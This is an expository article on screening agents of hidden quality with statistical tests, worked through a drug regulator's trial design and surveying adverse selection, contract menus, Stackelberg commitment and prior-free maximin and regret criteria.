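# Screening agents of unknown quality with statistical tests when the principal has no prior over types

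## The problem and its terms: a regulator, a company and a costly test

Screening, in economics, means designing an offer so that people of different hidden quality respond to it differently. A drug regulator faces this problem because it wants only effective drugs on the market, but the company that developed a drug usually knows more about it than the regulator does. The regulator can demand a clinical trial at the company's expense. If it sets the rules of the trial well, a company with an ineffective drug will see the trial as a bad investment and stay away, while a company with an effective drug will come forward. The difficulty is that the regulator doesn't know how many of the drugs in development are ineffective.

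Drug approval is the usual example, but the same structure appears wherever one party controls access to something and another must pay to prove its worth. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024), which first circulated in 2022 and prompted most of the later work, also mentions journal reviewers who assess scientific claims and managers who evaluate new features. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) adds venture funding.

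### Who knows what

In economists' terms, the regulator is the principal, which sets the rules, and the company is the agent, which responds to them. The principal first announces and commits to how it will treat each possible trial result. The agent then decides whether to take part.

The agent's quality is its type, written θ. In the simplest case there are two types, θ = 0 for a drug that does nothing and θ = 1 for a drug that works. More generally, θ can take many values, with larger values for better drugs, and the principal sets a threshold. Agents with types below the threshold are null agents, and those above it are non-null. The type is private information, meaning the agent knows it but the principal cannot observe it.

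Private information hurts the principal through its effect on who accepts an offer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, illustrates this with George Akerlof's used cars. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay no more than the average car is worth to them. If the owners of good cars value them above that price, they withdraw, and only the bad cars remain for sale. This is adverse selection. Because quality is hidden, an offer may attract the agents the principal least wants. With drugs, this can harm the regulator even if no good company withdraws, because many bad ones may apply.

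A contract states what the agent pays and what it receives in return. A menu is the set of contracts the agent may choose from, and the agent may also decline them all and earn nothing. Insurers use menus to sort their clients. In the Academy's example, an insurer offers one policy with a lower premium and a higher deductible, and another with a higher premium and a lower deductible. Clients reveal something about their own risk by choosing between them. A menu with a single contract can also sort agents, because they can decline it.

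In a statistical contract the reward depends on data. Bates and colleagues set it up as follows. The agent chooses a license function *f* from the menu and pays a cost *C* to run a trial. The trial produces data *Z*, whose probability distribution depends on the agent's type. The agent then receives a license to earn a profit of at most *f*(*Z*). Both sides settle these terms before any data exist. An agent of type θ that cares only about average profit therefore expects

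E_θ[*f*(*Z*)] − *C*,

and it enters if this is positive for at least one license function on the menu. Ordinary pass-or-fail approval is a menu with one license function, equal to the reward cap *R* if the drug passes and to zero if it fails. The expected profit is then *R* times the probability of passing, minus *C*.

### How a test can go wrong

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, which in a drug trial is usually the claim that the drug has no effect. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming that the null hypothesis and the rest of the statistical model are correct. A small p-value counts as evidence against that assumption. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), issued by the American Statistical Association, warns against interpreting the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

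The significance level, α, is a cut-off for the p-value that the regulator fixes in advance, often at 5%. If the p-value is no larger than α, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and the drug passes. A type I error occurs when a useless drug passes by luck. Statisticians often use the same phrase for the probability of this error, which a valid test keeps at or below α. A type II error occurs when a trial fails a drug that works. Power is the probability that a trial passes a drug that works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance document *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) ties power to an effect of a specified size, since a trial is more likely to detect a large effect than a small one.

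The type I error is the probability that a useless drug passes the test, and the power is the probability that an effective drug passes. These probabilities don't measure how common each kind of drug is.

### The $10 million trial

Bates and colleagues open with a stylized example. A company knows whether its drug is effective and can pay $10 million for a trial that passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. Whether this is a good test depends on how much approval is worth.

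Suppose first that an approved drug earns $100 million before subtracting the cost of the trial. A company with a useless drug has a 5% chance of approval, so its expected earnings are $5 million. The trial costs $10 million, so the company expects to lose $5 million and doesn't run it. Every approved drug is therefore effective.

If the prize rises to $1 billion and the trial stays the same, the 5% chance is worth $50 million. The company with the useless drug then expects to gain $40 million after paying for the trial, so it enters, as does every other company in its position.

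How much damage this does depends on how many such companies there are. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, the trial passes on average one of the 20 useless drugs (20 × 0.05) and 0.8 of an effective drug. Useless drugs then make up 1/1.8 of the approvals, or about 56%. In general, if π0 is the share of nulls among potential agents and all of them enter, the fraction of approvals that are null is

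π0 α / (π0 α + (1 − π0) × power).

This fraction is the false discovery rate. It can be far from 5% even when the type I error rate is exactly 5%, because the type I error rate is how often the test rejects a true null hypothesis, not how often a rejection is a mistake. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists confusing the two among the common misinterpretations of p-values.

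The regulator can fix the test by making it stricter. If only 0.5% of useless drugs pass, the chance at $1 billion is worth $5 million, and a company with a useless drug again expects to lose $5 million. Any type I error rate below 1% would keep it out. At exactly 1%, the company would break even and be indifferent between applying and staying out. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, assumes that an indifferent agent stays out when the principal needs it to.

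| Prize | Type I error | Expected profit with a useless drug | Expected profit with an effective drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5% | −$5 million | $70 million |
| $1 billion | 5% | $40 million | $790 million |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | −$5 million | $790 million if power stays at 80% |

Bates and colleagues leave open the condition in the last cell, which matters because a stricter cut-off on the same data also makes more of the effective drugs fail. If the trial's result is normally distributed, moving a one-sided test for benefit from 5% to 0.5% without enlarging the trial cuts the power from 80% to about 46%. A company with an effective drug still expects to earn about $450 million, so it still enters, but more than half of the effective drugs now fail. Keeping the power at 80% takes a sample nearly twice as large, and the FDA advises sponsors to adjust the sample size when they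 test at a lower α. If costs rise in proportion, the trial then costs about $19 million, which makes it an even worse bet for a company with a useless drug. A stricter cut-off therefore means that either some patients miss an effective drug or companies pay for longer trials.

### The test decides who applies

The 5% test led to no useless approvals at one prize, but at another most approvals were useless. The drugs in development and the test's error rates were the same in both cases. The difference came from which companies chose to apply. It is therefore not enough to take the sample as given and measure how well the test classifies it, as a textbook analysis does, because the rule for classifying applicants also determines who applies. Ramdas makes the more general point that a statistical rule both evaluates the data from an experiment and affects the incentive to run it.

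*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) proves a version of this for products of any effectiveness and for companies that choose how large a trial to run. For each p-value cut-off, companies take part only if their product's effectiveness is above a certain level. A looser cut-off lowers that level and brings in weaker products, while a stricter one raises it, possibly so far that some products better than the existing treatment are no longer worth the cost of a trial. Hossain and colleagues count these missing products among the regulator's false negatives, even though they never appear in the trials it receives.

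In their model the principal knows how effectiveness is distributed among companies and uses this to choose the best cut-off, but the level at which companies start to take part does not depend on that distribution. Similarly, in the drug example, the expected loss of $5 million follows from the prize, the cost and the type I error alone, while the figure of 56% also requires the ratio of useless to effective drugs. A regulator that does not know this ratio can still work out whether a useless drug is worth submitting, but not what share of its approvals would be useless if such drugs were submitted.

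### What the principal lacks, and what it must still know

Bates and colleagues assume that the principal lacks two things. One is knowledge of the type distribution, *Q*, which gives the frequency of each type among potential agents. Most of contract theory assumes the principal has a prior, a belief about *Q*, and looks for the contract that does best on average under that prior. Without a prior, the principal can't tell whether the 56% in the example should instead be 6%, as it would be with equal numbers of useless and effective drugs, or 86%, as it would be with 100 useless drugs for each effective one.

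The other missing item is the principal's exact utility, meaning how much it gains from each approval of a good product and loses from each approval of a bad one. This matters when the principal considers letting in some null agents. Suppose an approved effective drug brings a benefit *b* and an approved useless drug does harm *h*. With the $1 billion prize and 20 useless drugs per effective one, the 5% test yields 0.8*b* − *h* for each effective drug in development. The 0.5% test keeps useless drugs away but has lower power on the same trial, so it yields about 0.46*b*. The looser test is therefore better if *b* is more than about three times *h*. With 100 useless drugs per effective one, *b* would have to be about fifteen times *h*. A regulator that knows neither the ratio of useless to effective drugs nor the ratio of benefit to harm cannot make this comparison. It does know that the stricter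 test can never leave it worse off than approving nothing, whereas the looser test can if there are enough useless drugs.

The principal must still know the cost of the trial, or at least a lower bound on it. In the repaired example, a useless drug earns $5 million on average, so a company with such a drug would enter if it could run the trial for $4 million.

To keep null agents out, the principal must also know how the data are distributed when the agent is null, but needs no comparable knowledge about effective drugs. The principal can plausibly know this because treated and untreated patients in a randomized trial of a useless drug differ only by chance. But the calculation depends on the whole statistical model. The FDA notes that the true type I error can exceed the planned one when a test's assumptions fail. With a prize of $1 billion, an actual rate of 2% would turn a null agent's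 expected loss of $5 million into an expected gain of $10 million. Ramdas also assumes that the principal can verify the experiment, and considers strategic manipulation of data arguably impossible to handle.

Finally, the principal must know whether it gains or loses from each type, and therefore which types are null. Bates and colleagues assume that the principal's utility is zero when an agent declines, and that it never loses from a non-null agent or gains from a null one. They also assume that neither the gain from a non-null agent nor the loss from a null agent shrinks as that agent's reward grows. They need no further detail about the utility function to identify a good menu.

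With a pass-or-fail test, the regulator has to know the prize to tell whether 5% is strict enough. Bates and colleagues remove that requirement with menus built from e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when the agent is null. Chugg and colleagues point out that a contract can also deter null agents without the principal knowing their utility function, which describes how they value money, because the condition concerns only the average reward and the cost. A risk-averse agent will find a bet with no average profit even less attractive than a risk-neutral one would.

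The most demanding assumption is that the agent, in the example a drug company, knows for certain whether its drug works. Bates and colleagues concede that real companies seldom do. They argue that the regulator still needs to deter companies from testing useless drugs, because the supply of abandoned drug candidates is practically endless, and a company could always test one of them if doing so were profitable.

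## Screening when the type distribution is known: contract menus and Bayesian Stackelberg games (1970 to 2008)

Economists had studied hidden quality for about fifty years before statisticians began to design menus of tests for it. Only some steps of the economists' calculations use the type distribution, so a regulator without a prior can still carry out the rest.

### A market that collapses, and two ways to sort the types

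Adverse selection can lower the average quality of the goods on sale and even stop trade altogether, as in an example from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970). Car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car would be worth trading if both sides could see its quality. Buyers can't, so all cars sell at a single price *P*. Owners then offer only the cars with quality below *P*. These have an average quality of *P*/2, so a buyer values them at three quarters of *P* on average. Since this is less than the price whatever *P* is, nobody buys a car.

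This conclusion depends on the type distribution. If quality ranged evenly from 1 to 2 instead, owners would offer every car at a price of 2. The average car would be worth 2.25 to a buyer, so all the cars could sell. Akerlof's buyers know the distribution, so they can work this out.

Michael Spence asked how the informed side might escape such a collapse. In his 1973 model of the job market, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences summarises, workers know their own productivity and employers don't. Education doesn't raise productivity, but productive workers find it easier to acquire, so employers can take it as a signal. Suppose unproductive workers earn 1 and productive workers earn 2 once employers can tell them apart, and a year of education costs an unproductive worker 0.5 and a productive one 0.25. If employers pay the higher wage only to people with at least two years of education,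 an unproductive worker gains nothing by studying. A productive worker would be willing to study for up to four years to earn the higher wage. Any requirement between two and four years therefore separates the groups, and two years does so at the lowest cost.

The size of each group has no effect on these limits, but it affects whether the signal is worth its cost. A productive worker keeps 1.5 after paying for two years of education. If nobody studied and employers paid everyone the average productivity, all workers would be better off whenever more than half were productive.

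Spence's sorting works because education costs the two groups different amounts, which is a version of what economists call the single-crossing condition. In the drug example, both kinds of company pay the same $10 million for a trial, and the sorting works because they have different chances of passing it.

The uninformed side can also move first, as insurers do when they offer a menu of policies. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, worked out which policies remain on offer when insurers compete. In the only possible equilibrium, high-risk clients buy full cover, and low-risk clients buy a policy that leaves just enough of the loss uncovered to stop high-risk clients from switching to it.

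This can leave low-risk clients with little cover. Suppose that every client has an income of 100 and may lose 64 of it, with a probability of 50% for high-risk clients and 20% for low-risk ones. Clients value money by its square root, so they are risk-averse. Insurers that break even charge high-risk clients 32 for full cover and low-risk clients 0.2 for each unit of cover. A high-risk client would switch to the cheaper policy if it paid out more than about 9.2, so low-risk clients can insure only about a seventh of their loss.

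Here too, the limit doesn't depend on how many clients belong to each group, but the two policies last only if enough clients are high-risk. If fewer than about 9% are, an insurer can offer everyone full cover at the average rate, and low-risk clients will prefer it to going almost uninsured. That single policy can't last either, because a rival can attract the low-risk clients with slightly less cover at a lower premium, so the market has no equilibrium.

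### A seller's menu for two types of buyer

A monopolist has no rivals to undercut its menu, so its problem is closer to a regulator's. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, studied a seller that offers several versions of one product. A buyer's type θ is now a taste for quality, and a buyer who pays *P* for a product of quality *s* gains θ*s* − *P*. The seller knows how tastes are distributed but can't tell one buyer from another.

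Suppose there are two types, low (θ = 1) and high (θ = 2), and a product of quality *s* costs *s*²/2 to make. A seller that could recognise the types would offer low types quality 1 at a price of 1, and high types quality 2 at a price of 4. Buyers would keep no surplus, and the seller would earn 0.5 from each low type and 2 from each high type.

If the seller can't recognise the types, everybody buys the low package, because a high type gains nothing from its own package but gains 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 from the low one. The menu must therefore satisfy two kinds of condition. The participation constraint requires each type to gain at least as much from its package as from declining the menu. Incentive compatibility requires each type to gain at least as much from its own package as from any other package on the menu.

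Let the low package have quality *s*. Low types will pay at most *s* for it, so the seller charges *s*. A high type that bought this package would gain 2*s* − *s* = *s*, so its own package must leave it a surplus of at least *s*. The seller can then charge at most 4 − *s* for quality 2. The surplus *s* is the high type's information rent, which the seller gives up only because it can't tell who the high types are. Low types won't buy the high package, which costs at least 3 and is worth only 2 to them.

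Improving the low package earns the seller more from low types but forces it to cut the price for high types. If λ is the share of high types, the average profit per buyer is

(1 − λ)(*s* − *s*²/2) + λ(2 − *s*).

A small increase in *s* changes expected profit at the rate (1 − λ)(1 − *s*) − λ. The most profitable quality for low types is therefore 1 − λ/(1 − λ), or zero if that number is negative. High types get quality 2 whatever the value of λ.

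| Share of high types, λ | Low package | Price of the high package | Information rent | Average profit per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | quality 0.89, price 0.89 | 3.11 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | quality 0.75, price 0.75 | 3.25 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | quality 0.33, price 0.33 | 3.67 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 or more | none | 4 | 0 | 2λ |

At these prices a high type is indifferent between the two packages. If the seller lowers the high price by a cent, high types strictly prefer their own package, and a menu that offers both packages separates the types.

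At λ = 0.5 the seller turns away half of its potential customers, although each of them would pay 1 for a product that costs 0.5 to make. Serving them at any quality would lose the seller more on the high types than it would earn on the low types. Mussa and Rosen note more generally that if low types are scarce enough, serving them at all may be unprofitable.

A seller that misjudges λ can lose a good deal. If it designs the menu for λ = 0.5 and the true share is 0.2, it sells only to the high types and earns 0.4 per buyer instead of 0.625, a loss of 36%. If it designs the menu for 0.2 and the true share is 0.5, it earns about 0.86 instead of 1.

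The constraints don't involve λ, the share of high types, so any low quality between 0 and 1 satisfies both at the prices that go with it. A seller that knows only the two tastes can therefore predict what each type will buy, but not which of these menus earns the most.

### More types, and a regulated firm

With a continuous range of tastes, the seller needs the whole distribution rather than a single share. Write G(θ) for the fraction of buyers with a taste below θ, and g(θ) for the density of buyers at θ. Mussa and Rosen weigh what the seller earns by improving the product for buyers of type θ against what it loses on everyone above them. An extra unit of quality brings in θ from each of the g(θ) buyers at that point, but it lowers by one unit the price that the seller can charge each of the 1 − G(θ) buyers with stronger tastes. Per buyer of type θ, the marginal revenue is

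θ − (1 − G(θ))/g(θ).

The seller raises quality until marginal revenue equals marginal cost, which is *s* in the example. If tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 2, marginal revenue is 2θ − 2. The seller offers nothing to buyers with a taste below 1, who are half of the market. Buyers with the highest taste get the same quality as they would under competition. If the distribution makes marginal revenue fall over some range of tastes, the seller can't profitably sort the buyers in that range and sells a group of neighbouring types the same product.

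*Monopoly with Incomplete Information* (Maskin and Riley, 1984) extends the analysis to quantity discounts and to a wide class of demand curves. The seller knows the distribution of preferences but not any one buyer's preferences, and any buyer may decline to buy. With any finite number of types, only the highest type buys the efficient quantity. Maskin and Riley also show that the seller can ignore most of the incentive constraints. The constraints that limit the seller's prices are those that stop each type from taking the package meant for the type just below it.

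The same reasoning applies when the principal is a regulator. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, considered a firm that knows its production costs and a regulator that doesn't. The regulator asks the firm to report its cost and commits in advance to a price and a subsidy for each possible report. These pairs form a menu, and the firm chooses from it by reporting a cost. A low-cost firm could claim to have high costs, so the regulator has to leave it a rent to make an honest report worthwhile. Baron and Myerson choose the policy that maximises expected social welfare, which requires a prior over costs to compute.

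A drug regulator usually pays no subsidies and controls only access to the market. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, remove subsidies from Baron and Myerson's model and find conditions under which the best policy is a price cap. They also give conditions under which the best cap keeps every firm in the market. Otherwise, excluding high-cost firms can be optimal, so a principal who can't pay anyone must still decide whether to serve the least attractive types.

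All of these rents depend on the agent knowing its type before it accepts the contract. Alonso Alvarez, Ekren and Huang (2026), in *Principal-agent problems with adverse selection*, compare a participation constraint for each type with a weaker one that only requires the agent to do well enough on average, before it learns its type. In their model, the principal does at least as well with a single contract under the weaker constraint as with a screening menu that each type must be willing to accept. In the two-quality example with λ = 0.2, if buyers had to sign up before learning their tastes, the seller could charge an entry fee of 0.8, equal to their average surplus, and then sell at cost. Buyers who care only about their average gain would pay the fee, and the seller would earn 0.8 per buyer instead of 0.625. But a company that already knows its drug doesn't work won't accept terms that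 are good only on average.

### A leader, a follower and a prior

Game theorists study the same order of moves, without a product or price, in Stackelberg games. A leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and does what is best for itself. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the value of commitment with the game below. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

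| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays a, which gives it more than b whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is c, so the leader gets 2. A leader that can commit to b gets 3, because the follower then prefers d. Committing to a coin toss between a and b also leads the follower to play d, and the leader gets 3.5 on average. The leader does best by committing to play a with probability 2/3, the highest probability at which the follower is still willing to play d. It then gets about 3.67 on average.

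In a Bayesian Stackelberg game the follower can be one of several types. The leader doesn't know which type it faces, but it knows the probability *p*(*t*) of each type *t*. It chooses the commitment *x* that maximises

Σ_t *p*(*t*) · u_t(*x*, BR_t(*x*)),

where BR_t(*x*) is the best response of type *t* to *x*, and u_t is the leader's payoff against that type.

Suppose the small game has a second type of follower, which always plays c. The commitment that earned the leader 3.67 against the original follower earns only 1.67 against this one. It remains the leader's best choice while the new type makes up less than five sixths of all followers. Above that share, the leader should always play a, for a payoff of 2. As in the quality menu, the leader's best commitment changes with the shares of the types, even though each type's payoffs stay the same.

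With one type of follower, the leader can find the best commitment quickly. For each follower action, the leader finds the strategy that earns it the most among those that make this action a best response, and then picks the best of these strategies. Each search is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. With several types, this method requires a separate search for every combination of the types' responses. Four types with eight actions each give 4,096 combinations, and fourteen such types give more than four trillion. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2006 that the problem with many types is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

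Paruchuri and colleagues' algorithm, DOBSS, avoids listing the combinations. It gives each action of each type a variable that equals 1 if the type takes the action and 0 if it doesn't. Constraints allow a 1 only where the action is a best response to the leader's strategy. The result is a single mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve it by discarding large groups of combinations at once. The worst case is still exponential, but DOBSS was much faster than two earlier methods in simulated patrols against robbers. With two houses and fourteen types of robber, the earlier methods took about 1,000 seconds and DOBSS took less than 0.1. With four houses, the earlier methods could handle no more than five types within half an hour, while DOBSS solved games with fourteen types within 400 seconds.

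The police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a scheduling system built on DOBSS in August 2007. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes how the system randomised road checkpoints and, from November of that year, dog patrols in the terminals. The police are the leader in the game because attackers can watch the patrols before acting. In the largest game the police had 784 possible deployments, and each type of attacker could attack one of seven terminals or none. DOBSS solved the game with four types within 80 seconds, whereas an earlier exact method could handle no more than two types in 20 minutes.

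These methods need a prior, and Pita and colleagues illustrate theirs by assigning a 20% probability to a well-financed attacker and 80% to an amateur. When they varied the prior in a simplified game with two types and two checkpoints, the best patrol strategy hardly changed as the probability of one type rose from 0.1 to 0.9, and shifted noticeably only at the extremes. By contrast, over the same range of λ, the seller in the quality example goes from serving low types almost as well as it would with full information to not serving them at all. A vague prior may therefore be harmless in one problem and lead to serious errors in another, and the principal has to work through the payoffs to find out which.

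### The menu as a commitment

Designing a menu under a prior is a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The principal, as leader, commits to a published menu, and the agent, as follower, makes its best response by choosing from it. The incentive compatibility and participation constraints ensure that each type's best response is the contract intended for it. The principal averages its payoff over the types.

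| Part of the game | Seller with two qualities | Drug regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment *x* | Packages and their prices | The cut-off for passing and the reward for it |
| Type *t* | Taste of 1 or 2 | Ineffective or effective drug |
| Prior *p*(*t*) | 1 − λ and λ | π0 and 1 − π0 |
| Best response | Choose a package or buy nothing | Pay for the trial or stay away |
| Leader's payoff | Price minus production cost | Benefit or harm from approved drugs |

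For the seller at λ = 0.2, the best menu earns 0.469 from a low type and 1.25 from a high type, and the sum is 0.8 × 0.469 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.625. The regulator's calculation has the same form. Take the $1 billion prize again, with a benefit *b* from each effective drug approved and a harm *h* from each useless one. Under the 5% test both kinds of company enter, and the regulator's average payoff is

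0.8(1 − π0)*b* − 0.05π0*h*.

Under the 0.5% test on the same trial, only companies with effective drugs enter, and the expected net benefit per drug in development is 0.46(1 − π0)*b*. If benefit and harm are equally large, the looser test is better as long as fewer than about 87% of the drugs in development are useless.

Unlike a patrol schedule, a contract lets the leader promise money as well as actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study leaders that commit to payments depending on the outcome of the game, including games with several types of follower. Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020), in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, come closer to a statistical contract, with payments that depend on a random outcome and an agent whose type affects the probability of each outcome.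 The agent also chooses a hidden action, such as how hard to work. They prove that finding a menu within some fixed percentage of the best possible profit is NP-hard. For a fixed number of types, however, the computation time grows only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes, so a regulator that distinguishes only between useless and effective drugs would not face this hardness result.

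This approach requires a prior over types. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009), in *Learning and approximating the optimal strategy to commit to*, note that earlier work on optimal commitment assumed that both the payoffs and the distribution of types were known. In DOBSS, the prior *p*(*t*) weights the leader's payoff against each type but does not appear in the constraints that describe the followers' behaviour. A regulator without a prior can therefore still compute how every type will respond to every menu and, if it knows *b* and *h*, its own payoff against each type. It can't combine these into a single expected payoff, so when one menu does better against effective drugs and another against useless ones, it needs a different rule for choosing between them, such as comparing their payoffs under the worst possible distribution.

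## Design without a prior: worst-case and regret criteria (1950 to 2019)

Statisticians have had rules for choosing without a prior since Abraham Wald's 1950 book on decision theory. Economists later used these rules to design prices and contracts that don't depend on details the principal can't know, which may be the type distribution or something else.

### Decisions as a game against nature

Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, set out Wald's framework. A decision-maker sees data whose distribution depends on an unknown state of the world, θ. A decision rule turns the data into an action, and a loss function assigns a loss to each action in each state. A rule's risk in a state is its average loss there. A Bayesian averages the risk over states with a prior. The minimax criterion ranks rules by their highest risk in any state,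 as if an opponent called nature saw the rule and then picked the worst state for it. Hypothesis tests fit this framework. If the only loss is a loss of 1 for rejecting a true null hypothesis, a test's maximum risk is its highest type I error rate.

Contract theorists usually count gains instead of losses, so they speak of maximin utility. If *u*(*m*, θ) is the principal's payoff from menu *m* when the agent has type θ, the maximin menu solves

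max_m min_θ *u*(*m*, θ).

Taking the minimum over type distributions would give the same answer. An average can't be lower than its lowest component, so the worst distribution puts all its weight on the worst type.

Minimax regret compares each choice with the best one in hindsight. The regret of menu *m* against type θ is

max_m′ *u*(*m*′, θ) − *u*(*m*, θ),

and the principal picks the menu whose highest regret is smallest. The two criteria can disagree even in a tiny problem. Suppose a seller with no production costs must charge either 2 or 10, and the buyer's value is either 2 or 10.

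| Price | Revenue if the value is 2 | Revenue if the value is 10 | Lowest revenue | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

Maximin selects a price of 2, which guarantees a sale. Minimax regret selects 10, because losing a sale worth 2 is a smaller mistake than charging 2 to a buyer who would have paid 10. A seller with a prior would charge 10 if the prior put more than 20% probability on the high value. That seller would not need a separate regret criterion, because minimising expected regret under a prior is the same as maximising the expected payoff, as *Robust Monopoly Regulation* (2019) points out.

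Randomising the price can lower the regret further. If the seller charges 10 with probability 80% and 2 otherwise, its expected regret is 1.6 whichever value the buyer has. This works only if the buyer's value is fixed before the seller draws the price. Randomising doesn't help the maximin seller, because charging 10 with any positive probability lowers its guarantee below 2.

### When the principal doesn't know what agents believe

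Economists became interested in these criteria partly because some theoretically optimal mechanisms were absurd in practice. Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, describes an auction with two bidders whose values lie between 0 and 1. Half the time the bidders have the same value, and half the time their values are independent. Neither bidder knows which case has occurred. The seller asks for their values, sells to the higher bidder at the reported value, and makes each bidder accept a side bet that pays the bidder 1 if the two reports are identical and costs the bidder 1 if they differ. An honest bidder breaks even on the bet on average, while a bidder who lies to get a better price is sure to lose it. Both therefore tell the truth, and the seller receives the winner's full value for the good.

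The scheme works only if the seller knows the probability that the bidders' values are identical, and knows that the bidders agree on it. If the bidders thought it was 45% instead of 50%, each would expect to lose 0.1 on the bet and would stay away.

Robert Wilson objected in 1987 that game theorists assumed too much common knowledge among players. Economists now use "Wilson doctrine" for the broader view that a good mechanism shouldn't depend on fine details such as exact probability distributions. According to Carroll's survey, Wilson agrees with that view in spirit but was surprised to get credit for it.

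Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris made the objection precise in 2005 by asking when a planner can secure an acceptable outcome whatever the agents believe about one another. A planner can do this with a mechanism in which honesty is each agent's best policy whatever the others do, but this is sometimes more than the planner needs. In an example that Carroll adapts from their paper, no such mechanism works, but the planner can let one agent choose among three pairs of outcomes and a second agent choose an outcome from the chosen pair. The first agent's choice depends on its beliefs about the second, but every belief leads to an outcome the planner accepts.

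In this work, the planner doesn't know the agents' beliefs about each other. A regulator facing a single drug company largely avoids this problem, because the company's profit depends on its own trial and it has no rival's behaviour to predict.

### When the principal doesn't know what the agent can do

In *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015), a principal pays an agent according to its output. The principal knows some of the actions the agent could take, suspects there are others, and has no prior over them. Both sides care only about average payoffs, and the agent's pay can't be negative. The principal judges a contract by its worst-case average profit across all sets of actions that include the known ones.

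Suppose the agent gets a third of the output, and the principal knows of one action that costs the agent 200 and produces 1,800 on average. This action earns the agent 600 − 200 = 400, so the agent will choose another only if it also earns at least 400. The principal therefore pays the agent at least 400 on average and keeps twice that, or at least 800. In the worst case, the agent finds an action that costs nothing and produces only about 1,200.

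If the agent's share is α, the guarantee is (1 − α)/α times the most the agent can earn from a known action. In this example, a share of one half guarantees 700, a quarter guarantees 750, and one third gives the highest guarantee.

Carroll proves that no nonlinear contract, such as a bonus for reaching a target, guarantees the principal more profit than the best linear one. The principal knows only a lower limit on what the agent will earn and must use it to find a lower limit on its own profit. For any contract, Carroll finds a straight line that lies on or above the pay schedule and touches it where the worst case occurs. Paying along this line leaves the agent at least as well off, so the agent still rejects every action that earns it less than before. Along the line, the principal's profit rises with the agent's pay, so its guaranteed profit is at least as high as under the original contract.

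The theorem covers deterministic contracts. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, shows that if the best linear contract pays the agent a positive share, the principal can guarantee strictly more by drawing the share at random. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* proves that every contract in the draw should still be linear, and that offering the agent a menu can't raise the guarantee.

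### Pricing with no knowledge of the buyer

When the type distribution is the unknown, maximin may not rank the options at all. Suppose a buyer's value *v* can be anything from 0 to 1. Every price guarantees the seller zero, because the buyer's value may be 0. (Maximin becomes informative again when bad agents do harm and the principal's rules decide whether they enter.)

Bergemann and Karl Schlag solved this pricing problem in 2008 by minimising regret. A seller that charges *p* to a buyer with value *v* has a regret of *v* − *p* if the buyer buys and *v* if not. With a fixed price, the regret is close to *p* when the value is just below *p*, and 1 − *p* when the value is 1. The best fixed price is therefore 1/2, with a regret of up to 1/2.

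A random price does better. Let *g*(*p*) be the density of prices and *r* the lowest price. A buyer with value *v* accepts any price up to *v*, so the expected regret is

*v* − ∫_r^v *p* *g*(*p*) d*p*.

The seller wants this to be the same for every value above *r*, so that no value is worse for it than the others. Expected revenue must then rise exactly as fast as *v*, which requires *v* *g*(*v*) = 1. The density is therefore 1/*p*. Since the total probability must be 1,

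∫_r^1 (1/*p*) d*p* = −ln *r* = 1,

and the lowest price is *r* = 1/e, or about 0.37. A buyer with a value above 1/e brings in *v* − 1/e on average and causes a regret of 1/e. A buyer with a lower value never buys, but then the regret is only *v*, which is less than 1/e.

An argument in *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) also shows why no other rule can do better. Suppose the buyer's value is at least *p* with probability 1/(e*p*), for every *p* between 1/e and 1. Any price in that range then earns *p* × 1/(e*p*) = 1/e on average, and any lower price earns less. A seller who could see each buyer's value would earn the average value, 2/e. Every pricing rule therefore has an average regret of at least 1/e against this distribution, so its regret must be at least 1/e for some value.

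The random price is equivalent to a menu that offers different chances of getting the good at different charges, as Carroll's survey explains. In this example, a buyer with value 0.6 would choose a 49% chance for about 0.23, and a buyer with value 1 would pay about 0.63 to be certain of getting the good. The menu separates the types that buy, and the seller needs no prior to design it. But if values are in fact spread evenly from 0 to 1, the random price earns about 0.20 on average, while a seller that knew the distribution would charge 1/2 and earn 0.25.

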